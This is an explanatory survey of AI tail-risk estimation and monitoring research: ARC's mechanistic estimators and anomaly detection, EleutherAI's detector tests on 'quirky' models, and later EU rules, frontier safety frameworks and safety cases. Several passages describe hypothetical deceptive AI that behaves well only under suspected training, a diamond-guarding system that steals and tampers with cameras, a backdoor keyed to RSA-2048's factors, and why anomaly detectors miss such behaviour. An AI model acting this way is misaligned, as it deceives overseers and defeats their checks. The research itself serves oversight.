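ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) imagines an AI engineering assistant, M, that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector, C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it wouldn't. The input distribution, D, sets which project descriptions can occur and how common each one is. ARC wants to estimate the detector's expected output:

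E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

Because the detector outputs only 0 or 1, this average is the probability of a catastrophic action.

ARC assumes that the detector takes too many resources to run on every action after deployment, though developers can use it during training. Nobody yet knows how to build a good one. A simple version would be a group of language models that investigate each proposed action, but a more capable model might find a harmful action that the group would classify as safe.

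The usual way to prevent catastrophic outputs is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause them and developers train the model until those inputs stop causing them. Adversarial training doesn't help if the inputs are so rare that the red team never finds one. ARC therefore treats the red team's search as a distribution of inputs. Even a search that almost always fails has some probability of success, and developers who could estimate that probability could train the model to lower it.

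ARC is especially concerned about a deceptive model, which behaves well whenever it suspects it is in training. Suppose such a model mistakes training for real use once in a billion inputs. A red team would probably never see the mistake. But ARC argues that a catastrophic action is too complicated for an honest model to take by accident, so the deceptive model's probability of catastrophe would still be far higher than an honest model's. A rough estimate of this probability might be enough to tell the two models apart.

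### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a system's structure can help. Suppose that the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of the model and of the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

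0.000001 × 0.000001 × 0.000001 = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples to produce one catastrophe. Measuring the three conditions separately would take roughly a million samples each, or three million in total, and none of those samples has to contain a catastrophe.

Three million samples would give only a very rough estimate. A one-in-a-million condition appears once on average in a million samples, but 37% of the time it doesn't appear at all, so all three conditions would appear in only about a quarter of attempts. With 100 million samples for each condition, the final estimate would typically be within about 17% of the truth, and the total of 300 million would still be far below 10¹⁸.

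The saving depends on independence, which this example derives from the system's structure. For instance, an input might have three parts that the distribution draws separately, with each condition depending on a different part. Independence would then follow from how the system works. An analyst who merely assumed it would risk the error that common-cause failures produce in reactor analyses:

| Relation between the conditions | Probability that all three hold |
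|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| One occurrence in 1,000 comes from a cause that triggers all three | About 1 in a billion |
| They always occur together | 1 in a million |

In the middle row, 99.9% of occurrences are unrelated to the shared cause, yet the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a billion. ARC's 2024 essay gives a more extreme example, where an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once. If each is active for one input in 100, multiplying their probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, but even a very weak connection between the features would make that figure meaningless.

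### Estimates that don't generalise from samples

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it follows from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but illustrates it with a network whose average output, according to a simple analysis, should be zero. If someone tries 100 of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs and gets an output of 1 every time, an estimate from sampling would be 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the trials establish the output only for those 100 inputs and the estimate for the rest stays at zero.

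ARC believes that if the network outputs 1 for every input, there is a short explanation for this. The estimator may raise its answer to 1 only when it has that explanation. This caution would be excessive for most software, but it makes sense for a model that may behave well only because it recognises a test.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) applies the same rule to a model's internal parts. If two neurons were active together in 100 samples, that does not justify assuming that they always will be. ARC's estimators often treat quantities as unrelated at first, then correct the estimate if an explanation reveals a connection. Winer acknowledges that such presumptions can be badly wrong, but ARC is betting that whenever one fails, someone could point out a structural reason.

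### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation of the network can always do at least as well as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The explanation is for a computer to use, so it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

To state the principle in symbols, let θ be the network's weights and M(c, x) its output, with the catastrophe detector included in the network. The input x is random, and so is the context c, which determines the question that the estimator has to answer. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π, the context and an error tolerance ε. For every θ there must be an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, so that for every ε:

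- G runs in at most a constant multiple of (1/ε²) × (the time to run the network once)
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]
- G is mechanistic

Here E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and inputs, and Var_x is the variance over inputs. The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging the network's outputs on N random inputs takes N runs and has an expected squared error of the variance divided by N. Setting N to 1/ε² gives both limits. For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

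Varying the context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question. A short explanation can't list the answers for every possible context, so it has to capture something about how the network works.

Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and the estimator has time for 10,000 runs. The variance of a single run is about one in a million, so an estimator that matches sampling can have a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰. An estimate of zero easily meets that standard, because its squared error is only 10⁻¹². ARC therefore needs estimators that do much better than sampling. It expects to get them on trained networks, because an estimator that matches sampling on networks with no helpful structure should beat it on networks with a lot of structure. This is a reasonable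 hope, but nobody has proved it.

The principle also requires only that an explanation exists. In a more practical version, a second program observes the network's training and builds the explanation as it goes, in time proportional to the training time. Winer's reason for observing the training instead of analysing the finished network is that the finished weights might hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If the same were true of a network's weights, analysing them would fail, but a record of how they formed might still reveal the structure.

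### Early experiments on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes ARC's first experiments on estimating how often a small language model would produce a particular rare output on random inputs. The experiments compared a form of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the output, and ARC's own approach, activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extends it to rare cases. Both beat ordinary sampling, but ARC's approach did disappointingly worse than importance sampling.

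One of the activation methods, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal activity on n random inputs, just before the model produces an output. It splits each record into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, producing n² artificial records, and counts how often the model would output the target token. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, so the method can find an event that never occurred in the original sample.

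This works only if the two parts are independent. The method first removes simple correlations between them, but other kinds of dependence can remain. This was the competing method that tended to overestimate in Parulekar and Liu's tests, most of all for the rarest tokens. Their own splitting method also assumes that each dimension of the adjusted internal activity is independent of the others.

Importance sampling had a different problem. Its estimates for the rarest tokens often fell to zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer would not have those probabilities, since they are what the method is meant to estimate. The 2024 ranking may therefore depend partly on a correction that developers could not make in practice.

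### Networks with random weights

ARC then turned to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple function to them, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In the paper, the weights are random and the inputs follow a bell curve.

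For a single bell curve, a formula gives the probability of a rare event without any samples. A value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. But the answer is sensitive to small errors. If the standard deviation is really 1.1, the value exceeds 5 almost ten times as often.

In a network, the values after the first layer no longer follow exact bell curves, so Wu and colleagues describe them with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and approximates those of each layer in turn, up to the output, without running any examples through the network.

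For a fixed number of layers, the basic version provably matches sampling as the network gets wider. For sufficiently small error tolerances, an improved version is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only some kinds of layer function, but experiments with others gave similar results.

In tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the improved algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

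The test most relevant to rare failures involved estimating how often a value in the last of four hidden layers would exceed a high threshold. With the same amount of computation as the algorithm, sampling could use 5,695 inputs, which would include a one-in-570,000 event only about 1% of the time. The algorithm's typical error for events that rare was under 30%. It outperformed every alternative tested until the events were almost as rare as one in 57 million.

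### How far this is from a frontier model

The random networks in these tests had not learned anything, so they had no hidden behaviour to find. The guarantees cover only untrained networks, but the danger in a frontier model comes from what it learns in training. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

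ARC's plan depends on recording the structure that training adds and using it to improve the estimates. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Frontier models also have many more layers than the networks on which the algorithm did poorly, and they use other kinds of layers.

Another gap is that no formula can describe the messages people will send to a chatbot. Winer points out that nobody can deduce how often users ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because, although training might lead a model to deceive its developers, the outside world has not been optimised to mislead them. In simple cases, such as inputs from a bell curve with an unknown mean, ARC can estimate the mean from samples and calculate the rest. It has spent little time on more realistic cases.

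ARC has started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its estimators, but the contest is also about random networks.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe in advance requires a catastrophe detector and an input distribution. Mechanistic anomaly detection would instead check each output as the model produces it. It relies on trusted data, meaning examples that developers have good grounds to believe are free of misbehaviour. An output counts as abnormal if the model produces it for a different reason than it produces its outputs on the trusted data. "Normal" here is similar to the sense in which a normal event needs no special explanation.

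David Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* illustrates the idea with an AI system that guards a diamond. In the trusted data, the cameras always show the diamond in its vault because it is there. After release, the system steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras to show the same picture. Checking the output would not reveal the theft, but a mechanistic detector would detect that the picture no longer depended on the diamond being in the vault.

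In principle, such a detector could catch a kind of failure that nobody had seen or imagined, because it needs examples only of normal behaviour. But it must compare reasons, and no one has worked out how to do that. Researchers have instead tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity.

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose that μ is the average internal activity on trusted data and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each part of the activity varies and how the parts vary together. The distance of a new example x is

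√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the activity were a single number with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 would have a distance of 3. With many numbers, the formula also gives a large distance to unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary.

Unusual activity is only a proxy for the model behaving as it did for a different reason than usual. A harmless question on a new subject may produce it, and a harmful action may come from a computation similar to those in the trusted data.

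### Tests with Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which were trained to answer as accurately as possible when a question came from Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it came from Bob. The rule sometimes gave the right answer. The researchers built each detector from Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

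They scored the detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector that always ranks anomalies above normal examples gets 1.

In the original tests from December 2023, the average AUROC was 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the name Alice appeared. EleutherAI therefore made the task harder by using 16 names for each kind of behaviour and testing with names absent from the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, the best average fell to 0.87. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test examples, including Bob's questions, reached 0.94. That figure is less relevant to a failure nobody has seen, because these detectors need examples of the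 failure mixed in with the normal outputs.

EleutherAI then tried a more capable model, Llama 3.1 8B, with much weaker results outside arithmetic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report the average AUROC of all their detectors on each task:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
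| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On three other tasks, Llama had not learned to answer Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detectors' accuracy was close to chance. EleutherAI found that the detectors worked best when Alice's and Bob's questions produced clearly separate internal activity, and the separation was smaller in Llama. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and made the work a lower priority.

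Some results were more encouraging. The best detector on Mistral scored 0.93 even on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers agreed. It could therefore detect a difference in how the model was working that did not show in the output, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do.

Detection was also poor under distribution shift. On one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52. The large change in the answers probably made the change in behaviour harder to detect.

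Johnston and colleagues tested many kinds of detector and found that those based on a model's internal activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so combining several of them would add little protection. They concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks, and that the techniques might suit low-stakes uses but needed to improve before being used in high-stakes ones. The models were small and the anomalies simple, so the results don't show how well detectors would work on a frontier model.

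### A good score can still mean thousands of false alarms

AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, so a high score can give a misleading impression when they are very rare. Suppose that the scores of normal and anomalous outputs follow bell curves of equal width, and that developers set the alarm to flag 1% of normal outputs. In a million outputs with ten anomalies, the results would be:

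| AUROC | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 of 10 | About 10,000 |
| 0.87 | 2 or 3 of 10 | About 10,000 |
| 0.76 | About 1 of 10 | About 10,000 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.95, the detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each anomaly it caught. Developers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more anomalies. Frequent false alarms may be acceptable if each one only triggers a quick second check. If each one shuts the system down or requires a person to investigate, 10,000 false alarms could make the detector unusable.

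### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi doubts that a detector could distinguish a harmful anomaly from a harmless new situation. Suppose the system guarding the diamond encounters a robber with tiny flying robots for the first time and builds its own to fight them off. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason unlike any in the trusted data, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm. A detector with a looser definition of "the usual reason" might miss a deceptive system. A system that always did whatever would best help it gain power later would behave well in training and betray its owners after release, both for the same reason.

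ARC has proposed looking for signs specific to tampering. If someone removes half the actions of a system that defends the diamond honestly, a robber may succeed, but all the cameras will still show the same thing. If the system was instead tampering with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but incomplete, because a robber might also tamper with the cameras, and then removing half of an honest system's defences would produce the same kind of contradiction.

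In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi argues that some probabilities depend on facts that are not in the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur in about 8 prompts in a trillion. But if one in ten extremely untrue prompts also has the other two properties, the figure is one in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. Studying the model wouldn't settle which figure is right, because the correlation depends on what people write.

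According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". This is somewhat convincing for a deceptive model that is waiting for a particular signal, since it would need some expectation of when the signal might come. It doesn't help with accidental misbehaviour, because there is no reason for a model to represent how often users will happen to trigger it. Matolcsi also says that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this kind of knowledge meant.

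A deceptive model could also choose a signal that no test distribution would realistically contain. Matolcsi cites an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A random number of the right length would match one of the factors about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be too close to zero for training to use it to remove the behaviour. ARC accepts that this is a problem and says that solving it would need more sophisticated methods.

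Matolcsi worried most that estimating such probabilities might not work at all. When he wrote, ARC's method for language models had performed worse than importance sampling, and its other result was a mathematical one in a very simple setting. The 2026 result on random networks partly addresses this worry by showing that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on rare events. It doesn't address the objections about real users' messages or carefully chosen signals.

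### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has since put mechanistic anomaly detection mostly on hold. Winer thinks it could in principle solve both deception and reward hacking, but writes that he can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The organisation is now trying to explain why models perform well, since it would need such explanations before it could recognise an output produced for the wrong reason.

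Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so if training can produce a complicated model, a similar search can explain it. He gives the second bet less than a 50% chance of being right.

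Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically, handling real-world data and answering questions that sampling cannot answer. He presents the work as a backup in case existing ways of aligning and controlling AI stop working before AI is broadly better than people, and he thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that they will.

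Winer estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which he considers a good return for a small organisation. He notes that ARC's bets are now specific enough to test. If they are going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He writes that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC still could not work out how to describe and use structure in toy examples on simple models of computation.

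## Risk models of frontier AI and the scenarios they include

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A risk model for frontier AI describes how it could lead to a catastrophe, and estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. The risk model can cover only catastrophes that its analysts have thought of. EU rules now specify some of the catastrophes that the largest developers must cover, and the developers choose most of the others.

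### What EU law asks developers to foresee

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* in large part limit which risks the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has to analyse. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

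The intended purpose resembles a driverless car's operational design domain, since the provider writes it. The definition of misuse then extends the analysis to some uses that the provider did not intend. Under the Act's rules on risk management, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must:

1. identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended
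2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
3. evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after release
4. adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

The provider repeats these steps throughout the system's life. The residual risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because many small risks can together be unacceptable. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so it excludes even severe risks that neither could reduce. The explanatory *Recital 65* adds that the provider should describe the risks of foreseeable misuse in the instructions, but that the Act should not require extra training to address them.

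Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The company can foresee that some recruiters will reject everyone outside the top ten without reading their applications, so it has to evaluate that misuse. Then a popular AI writing assistant changes how it formats CVs, and the ranking software processes every CV in the new format as showing no work experience. Thousands of qualified applicants drop to the bottom of the list on the same day, at every employer that uses the software.

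A regulator could call this foreseeable, because the company knew that applicants use AI to write CVs. The company could reply that nobody would have predicted this particular change. As with Waymo's closed lanes, whether the event was foreseeable depends on how broadly one describes it. If the company is right, the risk enters its analysis only at the third step, after applicants have missed interviews.

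Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days before that date postponed it, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for a list of high-risk uses that includes recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

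The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or ask it to withdraw a model.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can show that they follow EU rules for the most advanced models by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with systemic risk, which comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

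The Code requires every signatory to analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps cause; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on incidents and near misses. For each risk, they develop scenarios, model the pathways to harm, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".

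The Code specifies only an "appropriate" number of scenarios, so one company might write one scenario for cyberattacks while another writes fifty. The Commission's AI Office would have to judge whether a single scenario was enough.

Two provisions allow for what the scenarios miss. The first requires a company deciding whether a risk is acceptable to leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The second requires the company's report to the AI Office to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The company thus records the normal conditions its decision depends on, but only has to cover departures from them that are reasonably foreseeable.

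### Joining scenarios to probabilities

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., December 2025), a review from the research organisation SaferAI, found that most work on AI risk does only one of the two parts of risk modelling. These are scenario building, which sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which assesses their likelihood and severity. Companies publish scores for what their models can do, but tend to measure whatever they have a test for rather than what a scenario shows to be important. Other researchers describe detailed pathways to disaster without quantifying them.

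A capability score is only one input to a risk model, because harm also depends on who uses the AI model, whom they target and how good the defences are. The review describes one way to use capability scores to estimate risk. Malcolm Murray, a co-author, showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. He then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack.

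For a whole scenario, the review quotes a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The table applies it to deaths caused by AI when hospitals can't provide emergency care. All the numbers are invented and cover one year. The third row involves an accident instead of misuse.

| Branch | Capability exists | Misuse or accident follows | Deaths follow | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
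|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a released model to attack one hospital group | 50% | 20% | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Criminals steal the model and remove its safeguards first | 50% | 2% | 30% | 0.3% | 10 | 0.03 |
| A hospital's own AI agent shuts down systems by mistake | 80% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.02 |
| An attack on a software supplier stops hundreds of hospitals | 50% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.005% | 10,000 | 0.5 |

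A developer who models only the first branch will report a 0.5% chance of deaths. Adding the second and third raises the total to 1%. If the acceptable limit were 0.9%, the same system would pass with one branch modeled and fail with three. The fourth branch barely affects the probability, but it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.1 to 0.6.

Touzet and colleagues propose first building scenarios in a form that can be quantified, then attaching numbers to their steps. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If a test shows that the released model can carry out these attacks, the 50% in the first, second and fourth rows becomes 100%, and the total probability rises to about 1.8%. Without the scenarios, readers could not tell from the test score how much the risk had grown.

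The network's risk estimate still includes only the paths that someone has drawn. A developer could allow for missing paths by checking how many past incidents and near misses followed one in its model. If only half did, doubling the estimate would be a reasonable start. But near misses are mostly small, and catastrophes may follow different paths.

### Counting the tail

Touzet and colleagues also insist that risk models include tail risk, because analysts who are short of time may underestimate the most severe outcomes. They point to two measures used in finance, value at risk and conditional value at risk. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% value at risk of $1 million, there is a 95% chance that it will lose no more than that in a day. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

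In the hospital example, about 99% of years have no deaths, so the 95% value at risk is zero whether or not the model includes the attack on the supplier. A regulator who saw only this measure would have no reason to ask about the supplier. The conditional value at risk, however, rises from 2 deaths to 12 when the attack is included.

The review's advice on priorities tends to have the opposite effect. Since nobody can list every scenario for a general-purpose model, the review recommends concentrating on those that contribute most to the overall risk. But an analyst has to estimate a scenario's contribution before ranking it, and after a quick first look could easily drop the supplier attack because it is a hundred times less likely than the attack on one hospital group.

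The review finds that five other industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) all combine probabilistic analysis with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare that is. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which keeps submarines watertight, does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them.

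Touzet and colleagues want a similar mixture for AI but think a fixed list of design basis accidents is unworkable. General-purpose models have too many possible behaviours, they can find ways around safety rules, and developers cannot directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can prove are safe, and argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero.

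That is stricter than the nuclear standard, which lets engineers show that an accident is extremely unlikely if they can't show it is impossible. A proof would also hold only for the properties and surroundings in its specification. Someone would still have to decide what to specify, which is much the same problem as choosing the scenarios.

### What published safety frameworks contain

A frontier safety framework is a company's public policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI study, scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well.

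| Subject | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Finding new kinds of risk | 0–10% |
| Using red-team findings to update risk models | 0–10% |
| Risk modelling as a whole | 4–41% |
| The whole framework | 8–34% |

Most companies track two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, but no framework describes a process for finding categories of risk that the company has not already listed. Meta scored highest on risk modelling because it publishes threat scenarios and commits to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophe. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its scenarios.

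Some companies explain in their frameworks why they leave out certain risks. OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if it meets several criteria, one being that it is measurable. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because there are no mature methods for studying how likely this is. These rules keep a framework practical, since a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure. But they also leave out the risks that people understand least, even though a lack of good studies is not evidence that a risk is small.

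The scores apply to companies' documents rather than to what companies do. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulation includes an audit that searches for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed, but such an audit would earn credit only if the framework committed OpenAI to carrying it out. A company can also score well for a process that works badly or that it never follows. The study predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

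SaferAI chose a demanding standard, and it helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third. But the low scores on new risks do not depend much on fine judgements, because most of the frameworks contain nothing on the subject.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

The US government already asks insurers to work out the cost of disasters that have never happened. In 2024, its terrorism insurance programme set out a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, giving the street corner, time and wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

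*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine process for imagining and assessing catastrophes from frontier AI. It sorts catastrophes into events that have happened, events that people have imagined but not seen, and events that nobody has imagined. One group would write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers would use a summary of the results. The process would then repeat, with each round moving some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

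The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the cost of one event. If an event happens once in 200 years on average and costs $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An estimate based only on past losses would be zero until the first such event, and far too high if that event came early.

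Carpenter and colleagues argue that identifying the possible harms of AI is harder than calculating their probability. Regulators of a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, whereas people assessing AI may not have thought of the event whose probability they need. A 2024 RAND exercise, in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, found that a language model of the time made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might have found other ways to cause mass harm with the model. The exercise could not show this because its organisers had already chosen the kind of attack.

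### Do probabilities for imagined events carry information?

The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses but a weak one for estimating probabilities, because insurers were asked how much the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. They could work out their losses from the buildings and workers they insured in the area.

Assigning a probability to such a detailed story is also hard. The chance of that exact bomb on that corner at that hour was practically zero. The probability of a whole class of events, such as any radioactive attack on a large city, is more useful, but the story's details do little to help estimate it. They may even mislead, because people tend to overestimate the probability of vivid events. Carpenter and colleagues expect detail to counter overestimates too, by showing how many things would have to go wrong before an implausible disaster could happen.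 They also recommend keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, which should help if people find their own stories too convincing.

Nobody can check a single estimate of one in 10,000 a year, but a large set of estimates is easier to test. Suppose underwriters give each of 300 independent scenarios a 1% chance of happening in a year. If they are right, about three of the events should happen each year, and there is about a 5% chance that none will, so a year with none would be fair evidence that the estimates were too high. If they gave each scenario a chance of one in 10,000, the same evidence would take a century without any event, and longer if the catastrophes had shared causes.

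The early steps of a scenario are easier to check than its end. In the hospital example, researchers can test whether a model has the capability, and a hospital can hold a drill to find out how long it copes without computers. These results can correct two of the three factors, but the third, how often criminals will attack this way, remains largely a matter of judgement.

Comparing scenario lists from independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios neither team has thought of. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all possible scenarios, there are about 100 in total, and the two teams have missed 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to think of the obvious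 scenarios first.

Probability estimates for imagined events are somewhat informative when they are based on steps in the scenario that someone has tested, or when there are enough estimates to compare with actual outcomes. An estimate for a single unprecedented catastrophe mostly reflects what the experts already believed. The scenario may still be worth writing, because it can reveal a missing defence even if no one can say how likely the disaster is.

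### Safety cases and erratic failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. People building a risk model trace events forward or backward to find how harm could happen, while people writing a safety case start with the claim that the system is safe and gather evidence to support it. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can therefore be convincing and still leave out many possible failures.

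Safety cases often replace a claim that can't be tested with a related one that can. For example, "this model cannot help attackers" might become "this model fails these 50 hacking tasks". High confidence is also hard to reach. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the conclusion is only about 82% certain.

Erratic failures are particularly difficult to address because no practical amount of testing can rule them out. An early framework for AI safety cases, which Clymer and colleagues published in 2024, addresses them through fault tolerance. The developer accepts that the model will sometimes fail and argues that the system around it can survive isolated failures. This argument works only if the safeguards rarely fail at the same time as the model, so common-cause failures are as much a threat here as they are to a reactor's backup generators.

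Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection to safety cases in 2011, which the SaferAI review applies to AI. She argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She thought safety cases would work better if their authors tried to show that the system was unsafe.

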